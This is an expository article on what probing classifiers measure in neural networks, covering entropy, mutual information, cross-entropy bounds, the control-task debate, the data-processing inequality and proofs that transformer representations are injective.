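# What a probe measures: mutual information, V-information and usable information in neural representations

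## Probes, entropy and mutual information

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small model trained to predict some property of an input from a neural network's internal activations. The property might be a word's part of speech, a sentence's sentiment, or whether a name refers to a person or a place. If the probe predicts well, the activations must carry information about the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what neural networks represent.

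Researchers disagree about what a probe's score measures. Much of the debate since 2020 has drawn on information theory, the mathematical field Claude Shannon founded in 1948, which measures uncertainty in bits. The central quantity in this debate is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A later alternative, V-information, counts only the reduction that a limited predictor can achieve.

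### From a word to a vector to a label

The word "love" is a noun in "love is blind", an example from *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020), and a verb in "we love cheese". The spelling is the same, so only the surrounding words show which it is.

A language model such as BERT turns each word of a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates that vector at each layer using the vectors of the other words. A word's vector at a given layer is its representation at that layer. Because BERT computes this representation from the whole sentence, "love" gets a different vector in each of the two sentences above. Older word embeddings such as word2vec give "love" the same vector in every sentence, so a probe given only that vector cannot tell the noun from the verb.

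To probe BERT for part of speech, a researcher runs it over sentences in which human annotators have tagged every word, and records the vectors at one layer. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the tags from the vectors, leaving BERT's own weights frozen, and scores it on sentences that played no part in the training. The simplest classifier is linear:

q(y | r) = softmax(W r + b)

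Here r is the vector, W is a matrix, b is a list of offsets, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b. A more flexible probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or more hidden layers between the vector and the answer. A linear probe can miss a property that an MLP finds. As *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, a linear probe therefore tests something narrower than whether the information is present.

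The literature uses several notations for these things. The one here is:

- X is the input, such as a sentence with one word marked.
- R is the representation that the network computes from X at some layer.
- Y is the property that the probe predicts. (Pimentel and colleagues write T.)
- B is a baseline, a simpler source of information to compare with R, such as the identity of the word without its context.
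- V is a predictive family, the set of predictors that an observer may use, such as all linear classifiers.

X, R, Y and B are random variables, and small letters stand for their particular values.

### How probing became talk of information

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies, one by Arne Köhn and one by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers on fixed word embeddings. A year later, Xing Shi and colleagues did the same with the hidden states of a neural translation system, which had no built-in syntax. They asked, "What kind of syntactic information is learned, and how much?" They had no unit for the amount of information, and reported how well their classifiers performed.

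*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method, and the word "probe", to computer vision. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and compared these classifiers to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. In ResNet-50, a standard image-classification network, the probe error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every step in between.

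Alain and Bengio had started by thinking about entropy, which made it seem odd that their probes performed better with depth. Each layer is a function of the one before, so it cannot contain more information about the image's class than the previous layer did (the data-processing inequality). They concluded that networks distil representations that are convenient to compute with, which is different from having more information content. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump has more information content, but only the photograph would help a person in the savannah.

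One of the founding papers on probing distinguished a linear probe's accuracy from an amount of information. The same paper also described probing as a way to ask whether a part of the model holds any information about a chosen factor, and this looser description became common. Belinkov found papers that interpreted good probe performance as showing the "quality" of a representation, or the "readability" or "extractability" of what it held, often without defining the term. Some interpreted poor performance as showing that the property was absent. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) still describes linear probing as a standard tool for reading off what information a network's representations encode.

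### Does the probe read the property or learn it?

Suppose a probe tags parts of speech with 97% accuracy. The network may have arranged its vectors by part of speech, and the probe may be picking up that arrangement. But the probe also trained on thousands of tagged words. Even if the vectors only identified each word, like serial numbers, a large enough probe could score well by memorizing which vectors go with nouns.

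In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked a question that later researchers kept returning to, which is whether high accuracy shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. They noted that if a representation preserves all the information in its input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task from it.

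They also found a way to see how much a probe can memorize. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Table" might become a past-tense verb everywhere. This control task has no grammar in it, so a probe can do well only by recognizing the word from its vector and remembering the arbitrary tag. Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on ELMo, a language model from 2018, and called the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity. The results for probes with default settings on its first layer were:

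| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The MLP scores only a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task. Both probes memorize a good deal of the random task, but the MLP memorizes far more, so its small advantage on the real task may come from the probe's own capacity.

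Comparisons between layers have the same problem. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, which suggests that the first layer represents part of speech slightly better. But selectivity rose from 26.0 on the first layer to 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer and that probes exploit it. The linear probe also reached 96.3% on a version of ELMo whose context layers had random, untrained weights, so a score in the high nineties is weak evidence that training taught those layers anything about grammar. Hewitt and Liang proposed thinking of a probe as a craftsperson rather than a thermometer, because its results depend on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation it is given.

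Pimentel and colleagues rejected the question as a false dichotomy. They argued that in information theory, learning the task from a representation is no different from finding that the representation encodes it. A probe can learn to predict Y from R only to the extent that R is informative about Y. On this view, even the 92.8% on random tags correctly shows that ELMo's vectors identify words well enough to look up a tag. This reply is coherent, but it depends on a particular meaning of "information", which needs a definition.

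### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of Y is the average uncertainty about its value before anyone has looked at R:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible values of Y, and logarithms to base 2 give the entropy in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and sixteen equally common tags would have an entropy of 4 bits. In the English text that Pimentel and colleagues used, the sixteen part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits, which is below 4 because some tags are much more common than others.

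Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once R is known:

H(Y|R) = −Σ p(r) Σ p(y|r) log₂ p(y|r)

The outer sum runs over the values of R and the inner one over the values of Y. (A representation is a vector of real numbers, which might seem to call for an integral. But there are only countably many sentences, so a network can produce only countably many vectors from them.)

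Mutual information is the difference between the two, the number of bits by which R reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R)

It is zero when R and Y are independent, and it reaches its maximum, H(Y), when R settles Y completely.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Let Y be noun or verb with equal chance, and let R take just two values, "a" and "b", equally often. When R is "a" the word is a noun with probability 0.9, and when R is "b" with probability 0.1. Before seeing R, an observer faces a fair coin, so H(Y) = 1 bit. After seeing "a", the remaining uncertainty is

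−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

and by symmetry it is the same after "b". So H(Y|R) = 0.469 and I(Y;R) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. An observer who always guesses the likelier label is right 90% of the time, yet R supplies only a little over half of the one bit there was to know. Accuracy and information are on different scales, and nobody can convert one into the other without knowing the probabilities behind them.

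These formulas use the true probabilities p(y|r), not a probe's estimates of them. Mutual information therefore measures how much an observer who knows these probabilities exactly can learn about Y from R, however hard the probabilities are to work out.

### Functions that keep information and functions that lose it

A function is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. A trained network with fixed weights normally behaves this way, so "love is blind" produces the same vectors every time. R is then a deterministic function of X.

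A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, so the input can in principle be recovered from the output. Doubling a number is injective, but squaring is not, since 3 and −3 both give 9. Alphabetizing the words of a sentence is not injective either, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give the same result.

An injective function of a representation preserves its mutual information with Y. In the noun-and-verb example, renaming "a" and "b" as 7 and 12 is injective and leaves I(Y;R) at 0.531 bits, while replacing both with 0 removes the distinction and reduces the mutual information to zero. Encryption with a fixed key can also be injective, in which case the encrypted text has exactly as much mutual information with Y as the original, even if nobody without the key could use it.

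### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

For a real network nobody knows p(y|r). What a researcher has is the probe's estimate of it, q(y|r), and a set of N labelled test examples. The probe's cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that it gives to the correct label:

H_q(Y|R) = −E[log₂ q(y|r)] ≈ −(1/N) Σ log₂ q(yᵢ|rᵢ)

E is the average over the true distribution of labels and representations, and the sum over test examples approximates it. Training a probe usually means minimizing the same quantity on the training data.

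The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average number of extra bits it costs to predict with q when the true distribution is p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

The KL divergence between p and q is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q agree. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping p and q generally changes its value. A probe's cross-entropy equals H(Y|R) plus the KL divergence between p(y|r) and q(y|r), averaged over the values of R.

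The noun-and-verb example can illustrate this with three probes that always pick the likelier label and differ only in the probability they assign to it.

| Probability the probe gives the likelier label | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 90% | 0.637 | 0.168 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.469 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.677 | 0.208 |

These probes have the same accuracy but different cross-entropies. The overconfident probe does worst, because its loss on each mistake is more than 6.6 bits. The probe with the true probabilities scores 0.469 bits, which equals H(Y|R), and no probe of any size can average less. With a real network, however, a researcher sees only the cross-entropy column, and cannot tell from a score of 0.637 how much of the remaining uncertainty lies in the representation and how much comes from a poor probe.

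## How a probe's cross-entropy bounds mutual information

A probe's own errors can only raise its cross-entropy, so subtracting the cross-entropy from the entropy of the labels gives a lower bound on the mutual information. This holds even though a researcher cannot tell how much of the cross-entropy comes from those errors.

### Deriving the bound

The derivation starts from conditional entropy, written as an average:

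H(Y|R) = −E[log₂ p(y|r)]

Multiplying and dividing by the probe's probability q(y|r) inside the logarithm changes nothing:

H(Y|R) = −E[log₂ ( q(y|r) · p(y|r) / q(y|r) )]

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so this splits in two:

H(Y|R) = −E[log₂ q(y|r)] − E[log₂ ( p(y|r) / q(y|r) )]

The first term is the probe's cross-entropy, H_q(Y|R). The second subtracts the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, averaged over R. Moving it to the other side gives

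H_q(Y|R) = H(Y|R) + E[KL(p‖q)]

The KL divergence is never negative because, for any positive number t, log₂ t is at most (t − 1)/ln 2. With t = q/p, this makes −KL = Σ p log₂(q/p) at most (Σq − Σp)/ln 2, which is at most zero because probabilities sum to 1. The cross-entropy is therefore never below H(Y|R), and subtracting both from H(Y) gives the bound:

I(Y;R) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y|R)

The right-hand side falls short of the mutual information by exactly the average KL divergence.

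Barber and Agakov published this bound in 2003, in *The IM Algorithm*, as a way to maximize the information sent through a noisy channel. Their q was a decoder that guesses the source from the received signal, and the bound is exact when the decoder's probabilities match the true ones. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, point out that researchers often cannot evaluate the bound because they do not know the entropy of the variable that q predicts. This is a serious obstacle when the variable is an image, but a small one in probing, where Y usually has a few dozen values at most and a researcher can estimate its entropy by counting how often each value occurs.

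Belinkov traces the idea that probes estimate mutual information to 2018, but Pimentel and colleagues later applied the bound to probing and worked out its consequences. For English part-of-speech tags, where H(Y) is 3.61 bits, their probe on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. BERT's vectors therefore carry at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tag, or 94% of its entropy.

### Same accuracy, different bounds

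In the noun-and-verb example, H(Y) is 1 bit and the true mutual information is 0.531 bits. The four probes below always predict the more likely label.

| Probability the probe gives the likelier label | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (bits) | Lower bound on I(Y;R) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90% | 0.522 | 0.478 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.677 | 0.323 |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 1.329 | −0.329 |

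Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability, while the bound depends on every probability. The probe at 0.8 is a little too cautious, but it loses only 0.053 bits, far less than the overconfident probe at 0.99. The bound of −0.329 bits in the last row is valid but useless, because mutual information is never negative. Barber and Agakov also got a few negative bounds, which they left out of a plot.

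Accuracy can also stay the same while the information changes. Suppose 90% of words were nouns. A probe could then ignore R, give "noun" a probability of 0.9 every time and be right 90% of the time. Its cross-entropy would equal H(Y), now 0.469 bits, and its bound would be zero.

Real probes with the same accuracy can also differ in cross-entropy, though the gap is smaller. Pimentel and colleagues' BERT probes for Basque, Indonesian, Korean, Turkish and Urdu all had 92% accuracy, but their cross-entropies ranged from 0.32 to 0.38 bits.

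### The argument for the best probe

Every probe on R gives a lower bound on the same mutual information, so the best probe for estimating it is the one with the lowest cross-entropy on new data, which gives the highest bound. Pimentel and colleagues make this argument under the heading "Bigger Probes are Better", against the usual advice to keep probes simple. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs with randomly varied depth, width and other settings, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and reported its cross-entropy on a separate test set.

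The heading overstates the argument, which favours the best probe, not necessarily the biggest. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of their MLP from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on real tags fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%.

The bound also supports their charge that "encodes the structure or learned the task" is a false dichotomy. If R were independent of Y, no probe of any size could average a cross-entropy below H(Y) on new data. (Pimentel and colleagues add in a footnote that the charge assumes Hewitt and Liang meant "or" exclusively.)

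Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random ones. Even an ambiguous word like "love" gets the same random tag everywhere, so the ideal model for the random task is a look-up table that returns a word's tag from training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorizing. They see no reason to want that, since learning a language takes so much memorizing.

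Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP probe often tagged singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, and that their linear probe did this much less. They suspected that the MLP was combining separate cues for plurals and for names in a way that was less faithful to ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the MLP makes fewer mistakes overall, so it is less likely to mislead. That is a good answer to the question of how much information the vectors contain, but it does not settle whether ELMo or the probe combined the two cues.

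### What mutual information leaves out

The random tags also provide the best argument for Hewitt and Liang. They assigned the tags at random after ELMo had been trained, so ELMo cannot have learned them. The MLP still got 92.8% of them right, because it could identify each word from ELMo's vectors and learn the word's tag from the labelled examples. Mutual information attributes the whole result to the vectors, because its definition treats the true probabilities p(y|r), including the mapping from words to tags, as known.

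A probe for real parts of speech could succeed in the same way. A stronger probe may give a tighter bound on the mutual information, but it can also make it harder to see what the network learned in training, which is usually what the researcher wants to know. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer beats the version with untrained context layers by 0.9 points. With the MLP, the lead shrinks to 0.2 points (97.3% against 97.1%), and ELMo's second layer, at 97.0%, scores slightly below the untrained version.

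Pimentel and Cotterell, who had both made the false-dichotomy charge, later accepted part of this. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), they say that the 2020 analysis failed to account properly for the data a probe learns from, and described only what happens with unlimited data. They list it as a counterintuitive property of Shannon's theory that data does not add information, because an observer who already knows the true distribution learns nothing more about it from examples. Such an observer has no task left to learn, so the question of whether the probe learned the task arises only for real probes, which start without knowing the distribution. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, went further and concluded that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

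### Zhu and Rudzicz's decomposition

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction with the same algebra that Pimentel and colleagues had used against it. Replacing H(Y|R) with H(Y) − I(Y;R) gives

H_q(Y|R) = H(Y) − I(Y;R) + E[KL(p‖q)]

H(Y) does not depend on the representation or the probe. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that a low cross-entropy can therefore result from high mutual information, which corresponds to "the representation encodes it", or from low KL divergence, which corresponds to "the probe learned the task".

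A probe's cross-entropy is the sum of H(Y|R) and a KL divergence. Neither term can be negative, so a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits means that both are at most 0.2 bits. A good score on new data therefore always requires information in R, as Pimentel and colleagues maintain. Zhu and Rudzicz are right about comparisons between representations, where either term may make one cross-entropy lower than another. With a single fixed R, the mutual information is constant, so picking the probe with the lowest cross-entropy is sound.

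The decomposition also gives Hewitt and Liang less support than it seems to, because the KL term measures how close the probe comes to the true probabilities, regardless of how the probe learned them. A probe that memorized a dictionary and one that found a tidy arrangement of the vectors could have the same KL divergence. The equation therefore shows that the probe contributes to the score, but not what the network had already done.

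Zhu and Rudzicz recommend judging probes against a control instead of by cross-entropy alone. According to their derivation, selectivity measured in cross-entropy estimates I(Y;R) with an error that is again a difference between KL divergences. They find nearly the same error for the control function, a rival baseline proposed by Pimentel and colleagues that alters the representation instead of the labels.

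The derivation assumes that the random tags are independent of R, which Hewitt and Liang's are not. Each word keeps its tag, and ELMo's vectors identify words well. If R identifies the word exactly, it also fixes the random tag, and no uncertainty about that tag remains. The control cross-entropy then consists entirely of KL divergence, and selectivity in bits becomes

E[KL on the random tags] − H_q(Y|R)

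A probe does well on this measure if it predicts the real tags and fits an arbitrary dictionary badly. The measure imposes the penalty on memorizing that Hewitt and Liang wanted and Pimentel and colleagues disliked, but it does not estimate mutual information.

Zhu and Rudzicz also tested more than 10,000 probe settings on English, French and Spanish, and report that the two criteria "highly agree". The rank correlations between the criteria are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement. They call these strong compared with the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion, which range from 0.06 to 0.18. Belinkov's survey repeats that the criteria are almost equivalent in practice. The numbers look more like evidence that all these rankings are only weakly related, and that switching from accuracy to cross-entropy can change which probe looks best.

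Recent guidance has stayed closer to Hewitt and Liang. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends using simple probes where possible and comparing them with baselines trained on random representations. It also warns that a highly nonlinear probe may construct the property from random noise. The bound rules this out on new data if the noise is independent of Y. However, a probe can construct the property from the vectors of an untrained network, because these still depend on the word even though they look random.

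The dispute also extends to large language models. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, argue that probes of these models' abilities still train on correct answers, so they may learn the task from those answers. They instead train the language model itself with randomly assigned rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct, and measure how much it improves.

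### What the bound needs in practice

The inequality relates exact quantities, and a researcher has only estimates of them.

H(Y) is estimated from how often each tag occurs in annotated text. This "plug-in" estimate tends to be too low when there are few examples relative to the number of tags. The usual approximation for the shortfall is (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, with K tags and N independent examples. For 16 tags and 200,000 words, that is about 0.00005 bits, which is negligible. Underestimating H(Y) only makes the lower bound on mutual information more conservative.

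Overestimating the label entropy is worse than underestimating it, because the supposed lower bound can then exceed the true mutual information. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, propose an estimator that replaces both entropies with the cross-entropies of trained models. Each cross-entropy is at least as large as the entropy it replaces, so the difference between the two cross-entropies is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the mutual information. They still recommend it as an estimate without a guarantee.

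The cross-entropy in the bound is an expected value, and a test set provides only an average over N examples. If a probe's loss on any one example never exceeds F bits, McAllester and Stratos give a margin that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

expected cross-entropy = test average ± F √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

A probe that never gives a tag a probability below 1/1024 has F = 10. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.09 bits for the 24,958 words in Pimentel and colleagues' English test set and 0.67 bits for the 412 words in their Marathi one. Their Marathi figures imply at least 2.41 bits of mutual information, and a 0.67-bit margin would lower that minimum to 1.74. The formula covers the worst case, so the typical error is smaller, but it also assumes independent examples, and neighbouring words in a sentence are not independent. If the probabilities have no lower limit, the formula gives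 no margin, because one confident mistake can add any number of bits to the cross-entropy.

The probe must also be fixed before anyone looks at the test set. Loss on the training data gives no bound. If a researcher labels every word in a corpus by tossing a coin, the labels are independent of R and the mutual information is zero. But if every vector is different, a large enough probe can still memorize all the training labels and bring its training loss close to zero, which would suggest nearly 1 bit of information. On new words, its cross-entropy would average at least 1 bit. Picking the best of 50 probes by their test scores would cause a milder version of the same error. Pimentel and colleagues avoided this by choosing on validation data.

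### Why the bound cannot rank layers

Researchers often probe two layers and conclude that the one with the better score contains more information about Y. Call the layers R₁ and R₂ and their probes q₁ and q₂. The difference between their lower bounds is

H_q₂(Y|R₂) − H_q₁(Y|R₁) = I(Y;R₁) − I(Y;R₂) − E[KL₁] + E[KL₂]

Because H(Y) cancels, we can compare how much two variables reveal about a third without knowing the third's entropy, as Poole and colleagues note. But the KL terms remain, and they may differ.

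Suppose that R₁ is the representation in the noun-and-verb example, which has 0.531 bits of mutual information, and that its probe is the overconfident one that assigns probability 0.99 to the more likely label. In R₂, the more likely label is correct 85% of the time, so the mutual information is 0.390 bits, and the probe's probabilities are exactly right. The bounds are 0.323 bits for R₁ and 0.390 bits for R₂. R₂ therefore has the higher bound by 0.07 bits, even though its mutual information is 0.14 bits lower.

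A gap between two layers' probe scores, however large, does not on its own show which layer has more mutual information with Y. Each layer's mutual information lies between its lower bound and H(Y), so the true difference I(Y;R₁) − I(Y;R₂) can be anything from −H_q₁(Y|R₁) to +H_q₂(Y|R₂), a range that always includes zero. Ranking the layers by mutual information requires further information, such as how close each probe came to the true probabilities.

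Rankings of probe scores can still be stable. Belinkov mentions a few studies in which more complex probes scored higher but ranked representations in much the same order. To determine how much data such a comparison needs, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, suggest running a small pilot study and then collecting enough training data to bring the theoretical error of each probe below half the difference the pilot found. Their example, about 40,000 training examples for an error of 0.05 with 4,096-dimensional vectors, rests on a miscount. They multiply the 2³² possible values of a weight by the number of weights, but the number of possible probes is 2³² raised to the power of the number of weights. With the correct count, the theoretical error is above 1, which is too large to put any limit on the error in accuracy. Their experiments support the method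 better, because with datasets of the recommended size they detected the difference between two probes more than 80% of the time. More data makes it more certain which probe scores higher, but not which layer has more mutual information with Y.

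## Why every layer of a network can contain all the information in its input

If a network gives different inputs different vectors at every layer, then every layer has exactly the same mutual information with Y as the raw text does. In that case, better probes could not rank the layers by mutual information.

### The data-processing inequality

A network sees only its input, so its layers can reveal something about Y only through X. Information theorists write this as a chain:

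Y → X → R₁ → R₂ → …

Here R₁ is the whole first layer (the vectors of all the words together), R₂ is the whole second layer, and so on. According to the data-processing inequality, mutual information with Y never rises along the chain:

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;R₁) ≥ I(Y;R₂) ≥ …

The proof counts the information that X and R₁ jointly hold about Y in two ways, starting from X or starting from R₁:

I(Y;X) + I(Y;R₁|X) = I(Y;R₁) + I(Y;X|R₁)

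The term I(Y;R₁|X) is what R₁ adds about Y for an observer who already knows X. It is zero, because that observer can compute R₁. Rearranging gives

I(Y;X) − I(Y;R₁) = I(Y;X|R₁)

The right-hand side is never negative, which proves the first inequality, and the same argument works for each later layer. The equation also gives exactly how much information about Y the first layer loses, which is the amount the input would still add for someone who knows R₁.

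Suppose the input is one of four equally likely phrases. In "love is blind" and "love hurts" the word "love" is a noun, and in "we love cheese" and "they love jazz" it is a verb. Y is the part-of-speech tag of "love", so the input has 1 bit of information about Y. An injective layer gives the four phrases four different outputs and keeps the whole bit. A layer that gives the two noun phrases the same output also keeps the whole bit, although it no longer distinguishes those phrases. If a layer instead gives "love is blind" and "we love cheese" the same output, that output occurs half the time and doesn't reveal the tag, so the layer keeps only 0.5 bits. An injective layer therefore preserves the information about every property of the input, but a layer can also discard some information about its input and still keep all the information about a particular Y.

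### The proof for BERT and its assumption

Pimentel and colleagues applied the inequality to BERT under the heading "You Know Nothing, BERT". If BERT is injective, some function BERT⁻¹ turns its vectors back into the sentence. Using the inequality once for BERT and once for this inverse gives

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;BERT(X)) ≥ I(Y;BERT⁻¹(BERT(X))) = I(Y;X)

The line begins and ends with the same quantity, so every quantity in between must equal it too. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues called this a cynical result. If probing means estimating mutual information, then looking for syntax in a sentence's vectors is "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance.

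The proof is sound if BERT is injective, so Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never produces the same vector twice, for any two words in any two sentences. They call this assumption mild, arguing that a repeat is infinitely unlikely because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many points in the vector space. In a footnote, they compare it to drawing every vector at random from a Gaussian distribution, which would repeat a vector with probability zero.

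Counting shows only that the vectors could all differ. Word2vec uses the same kind of space, yet it gives "love" the same vector in every sentence. A network's vectors also aren't independent, because it computes them all from one set of weights, and the functions it uses can give different inputs the same output. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. If a one-neuron network computes max(0, wx), the inputs 1 and 2 both give 0 whenever the weight w is negative, which is half of all possible weights. To justify the assumption, we have to examine how the vectors depend on the weights.

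The assumption that each single vector identifies its whole sentence is also stronger than necessary, because the proof only requires different sentences to have different sequences of vectors. Some information is lost before the text reaches the network. For example, one version of BERT converts its text to lower case, so none of its layers can use the capital letter to tell "Polish" from "polish".

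### A proof for decoder-only transformers

In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied decoder-only transformers, the GPT-style models that predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. They proved that if such a model starts with random weights and trains by gradient descent for any finite number of steps, then with probability one, any two different prompts within its maximum length give different vectors, or states, at their last token.

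The proof fixes two prompts, s and s′, and varies the weights θ. Let r(s;θ) be the state at the last token of s in the final layer, and let

h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖²

The prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. The usual parts of a transformer, such as attention, normalization and smooth activation functions, are real-analytic, which means that near any point they equal a convergent power series. Combining real-analytic functions gives another real-analytic function, so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set with no volume. If h were (θ₁ − θ₂²)², for example, the collisions would form a parabola in the (θ₁, θ₂) plane, and a randomly chosen point has probability zero of landing on it. The argument does not cover ReLU, because its output is constant for all negative inputs.

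A single setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, we can switch off the rest of the network so that the final state records only that token and its position. If they differ earlier, we can make an attention head attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy the information there. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of sets with zero volume has zero volume, the set of weights that fail to separate at least one pair also has zero volume.

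With probability one, randomly initialized weights still produce no collisions after training by gradient descent. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this map is locally invertible except on a set of measure zero. It can therefore stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but cannot flatten a region with volume into a set with none.

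von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, worked out the argument layer by layer. At each layer, either some pair of prompts collides whatever the weights are, or collisions have measure zero. The token embeddings that enter the first layer are an example of inevitable collisions, because the last token's embedding does not depend on the earlier words. The result even extends to a model's output. Under the same conditions, as Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) show in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, the probabilities that a model gives to possible responses almost surely identify its prompt.

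A set of weights with probability zero can still include every setting a computer can store, because there are only finitely many of those and any finite set has measure zero. Strictly, then, the theorem proves nothing about any model that has actually been run. Von Strauss acknowledges this limit and presents the result as one about idealized training with real numbers. He also places gradient clipping and low-precision updates, both common in practice, outside its scope. Evidence about actual models has to come from experiments.

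### Searching for collisions and recovering prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found no collisions in any layer of the six models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last.

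In a second test, Nikolaou and colleagues examined cases where collisions seemed most likely. They took the 10 prompts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. Again they found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion comparisons per model. That figure matches Gemma 3, which has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, but the same calculation for GPT-2, the other model in the test, gives only about 13 billion.

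They also recovered prompts from hidden states with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the states at every position of one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and repeats the search for each later position. It recovered all 100 of its GPT-2 test prompts exactly, including some made of random tokens. Because SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first, it took an average of 28 seconds per 20-token prompt. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour.

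According to the theorem, the final token's state alone also contains enough information to identify the prompt, but nobody has an efficient way to recover the prompt from it. Recovering a 20-token GPT-2 prompt takes at most about a million trials when all the tokens' states are available, whereas a blind search using only the last state would have to cover about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, give a more detailed picture of the cost. Their method adjusts a continuous vector by gradient descent until it reproduces the observed state, and only then checks the real tokens nearest to it. They tried three settings on 10-token web prompts, using the last layer of the smallest GPT-2:

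| Maximum steps per token | Maximum tokens checked | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

SIPIT recovered all 100 such prompts in full, at 0.65 seconds per token. The states were the same in these runs, so a recovery rate of 35% doesn't show that information was missing. Most of the failures were common words such as "the" and "of", whose embeddings have many close neighbours.

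### One word's vector or the whole layer

Probes for part of speech usually receive the vector of one word, and the theorem must be applied to such vectors with care. In a decoder-only model, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, a restriction called causal masking. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "love your neighbour", but because it comes first in both sentences, it has the same vector in both at every layer. The assumption that every vector is unique is therefore false for these models. A word's vector can identify only the text up to and including that word.

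The data-processing inequality also allows a single word's vector to gain mutual information with depth. Layer 8 as a whole is a function of layer 2 as a whole, but attention brings in information from other words, so one word's vector at layer 8 is not a function of that word's vector at layer 2 alone. The vector certainly gains information between the embeddings, which do not depend on the context, and the first layer. If the first layer already distinguishes all the text that the word can attend to, as the layer-by-layer version of the theorem implies, later layers cannot add any more.

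BERT has no causal mask, so each of its vectors can depend on the whole sentence. But Słowikowski and Majewski point out that the proof does not cover models of this type. A similar proof looks feasible, since BERT's activation function is real-analytic. For now, though, only the counting argument applies to BERT, the model that started the discussion.

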